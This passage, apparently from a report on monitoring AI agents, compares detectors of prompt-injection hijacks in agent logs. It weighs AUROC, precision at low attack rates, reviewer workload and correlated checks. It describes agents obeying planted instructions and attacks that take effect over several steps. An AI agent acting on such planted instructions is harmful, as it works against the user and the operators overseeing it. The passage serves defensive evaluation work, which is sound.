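The detectors' performance dropped most when they were tested on another benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues applied the five detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded runs from AgentDojo, the simulated tasks used in the replay tests. All five had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same five designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when the team trained them on AgentDojo, so the AgentDojo logs do contain differences that a detector can use.

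Those differences may not be useful elsewhere, because real attackers don't all use the same few phrases. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked logs and in none of its clean ones, so a simple search for them had an AUROC of 0.998.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It may do better because it compares actions with the user's request. However, Meta tested the prompt on AgentDojo, which could make the result optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude. The Claude version's precision on AgentDrift was only 5.4%, so a good result on one set of logs doesn't guarantee a usable threshold on another.

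### Attempted and successful attacks

An attempt occurs when the agent receives a planted instruction, and it succeeds only if the agent acts on that instruction. An operator looking for pages to block wants to know about attempts, but the school administrator with the purifier report needs to know whether one succeeded.

The same alarms can have very different precision for detecting attempted attacks and for detecting successful ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs contain a planted instruction and the agent obeys it in one. A detector flags 90% of the runs with an instruction, whether or not the agent obeys, and 1% of the rest. It raises 90 + 99 = 189 alarms on average. About 48% of these are for runs with a planted instruction, but only about 0.5% are for runs in which the agent obeyed it.

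Detectors that judge the agent's actions should be better at recognising successful attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tested this on 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which the attacker didn't reach the goal. A word-frequency detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8% of them, AlignmentCheck with Llama 21.2%, and AlignmentCheck with Claude 6.3%. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because AgentDojo counts an attack as unsuccessful even if the agent partly obeyed it.

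DriftNet flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks in its own test. The six-feature baseline flagged 17.0% of the same logs but only 9.0% of ordinary clean logs, probably because it reacted to words in the planted text. DriftNet's result is impressive, but the agent in AgentDrift explicitly explains its refusals. An agent that silently ignored an instruction would leave less evidence in the log for a detector to use.

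Finishing the user's task isn't evidence that an attack failed. For *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), Liu, Han and colleagues collected 479 runs in which the agents continued their main work while an attack took effect over several steps. They tested tools that review each message or action with lasting or outside effects before it happens. Their own tool, running on Claude Sonnet 5, blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and 6% to 8% of the others. The strongest competing tool on the same model blocked 44% to 47% of those actions and 16% to 33% of the others.

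Those false blocks are counted per action. If a clean run contained three such actions and errors were independent, the better tool would wrongly block at least one action in about 17% to 22% of such runs. The tests used Claude Code and Codex, two agents built mainly for programming, so the rates may differ for web research.

### How many alarms people can review

On average, a reviewer has to read 1 divided by the precision alarms to find one manipulated run. In the example with one manipulated run in 10,000, that is about 112 alarms. At 15 minutes per alarm, finding one manipulated run takes about 28 hours.

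A detector that misses a few more attacks can therefore be the better choice. For every 1,000 runs at a 2% attack rate, the detector that combines behaviour and tools finds about 15 hijacked runs and raises 203 alarms, which would take about 51 hours to review. The tool-sequence detector finds about 14 and raises 58 alarms, which would take less than 15 hours.

An operator could also base the number of runs to review on the time available. A reviewer with time for 20 runs a week would read the 20 with the highest scores. AUROC is a poor guide to how well this works because it measures the ranking of all the runs, and only the highest-scoring ones matter here. In DriftNet's test, 12 of the 14 false alarms had scores above 0.99, so a stricter threshold would have removed few of them.

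The operator can adjust the threshold on recent logs, without knowing which ones are manipulated, by choosing the number of alarms. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled logs from a kind of task missing from training. It reduced the false alarms, but changing the threshold doesn't improve how well a detector ranks manipulated logs above normal ones, and at a 2% attack rate the tool-sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

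### Combining checks

An auditor with two checks could investigate only the runs that both flag. Suppose each check catches 90% of manipulated runs and flags 1% of clean ones. If the checks' errors were independent, the auditor could multiply these rates, so the pair would catch 81% of manipulated runs and flag 0.01% of clean ones. With one manipulated run in 10,000, about 45% of the alarms would then be real.

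But the three checks' errors are unlikely to be independent. An unfamiliar subject can cause all three to flag the same clean run, because the run may open new domains, contain queries that fall below a similarity threshold, and end with an answer the model couldn't have given from memory.

If r is the correlation between the false alarms of two checks, the share of clean runs that both flag is

F₁F₂ + r · √[F₁(1 − F₁)F₂(1 − F₂)].

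The next table applies this to the example, with the detection rate kept at 81%.

| Correlation between false alarms | Clean runs flagged by both checks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit. With a correlation of 1, the second check removes no false alarms and loses some of the manipulated runs.

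There is little evidence on how strongly real checks are correlated. Abbasi and colleagues report that the two versions of AlignmentCheck agreed on which logs to flag with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Part of that agreement comes from both versions being right, so the figure doesn't measure how often they raise the same false alarm. Both versions also use the same prompt, so two unrelated checks might agree less.

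The auditor could instead investigate every run that at least one check flags. If their errors were independent, two checks that each miss 10% of manipulated runs would together miss only 1%. But a page classifier and a replay that looks for planted instructions would probably both miss the forum post about the purifier fire, so combining them would barely lower the miss rate for attacks like it.

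The auditor can avoid assuming that the two checks are independent by applying both to the same clean runs and test attacks, then counting how often each combination of results occurs. If the second check takes a lot of compute, such as rerunning the agent without a suspicious page, the auditor only has to apply it to the runs that the first check flagged.

In the example, the first check flags about 101 of 10,000 runs. Suppose the second check confirms 80% of the manipulated runs among them and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean ones. An average of 0.72 real alarms and 5 false ones then remain, so about one alarm in eight is real. The auditor has to measure that 5% on clean runs that the first check flagged, because whatever caused a false alarm in the first check may also cause one in the second.
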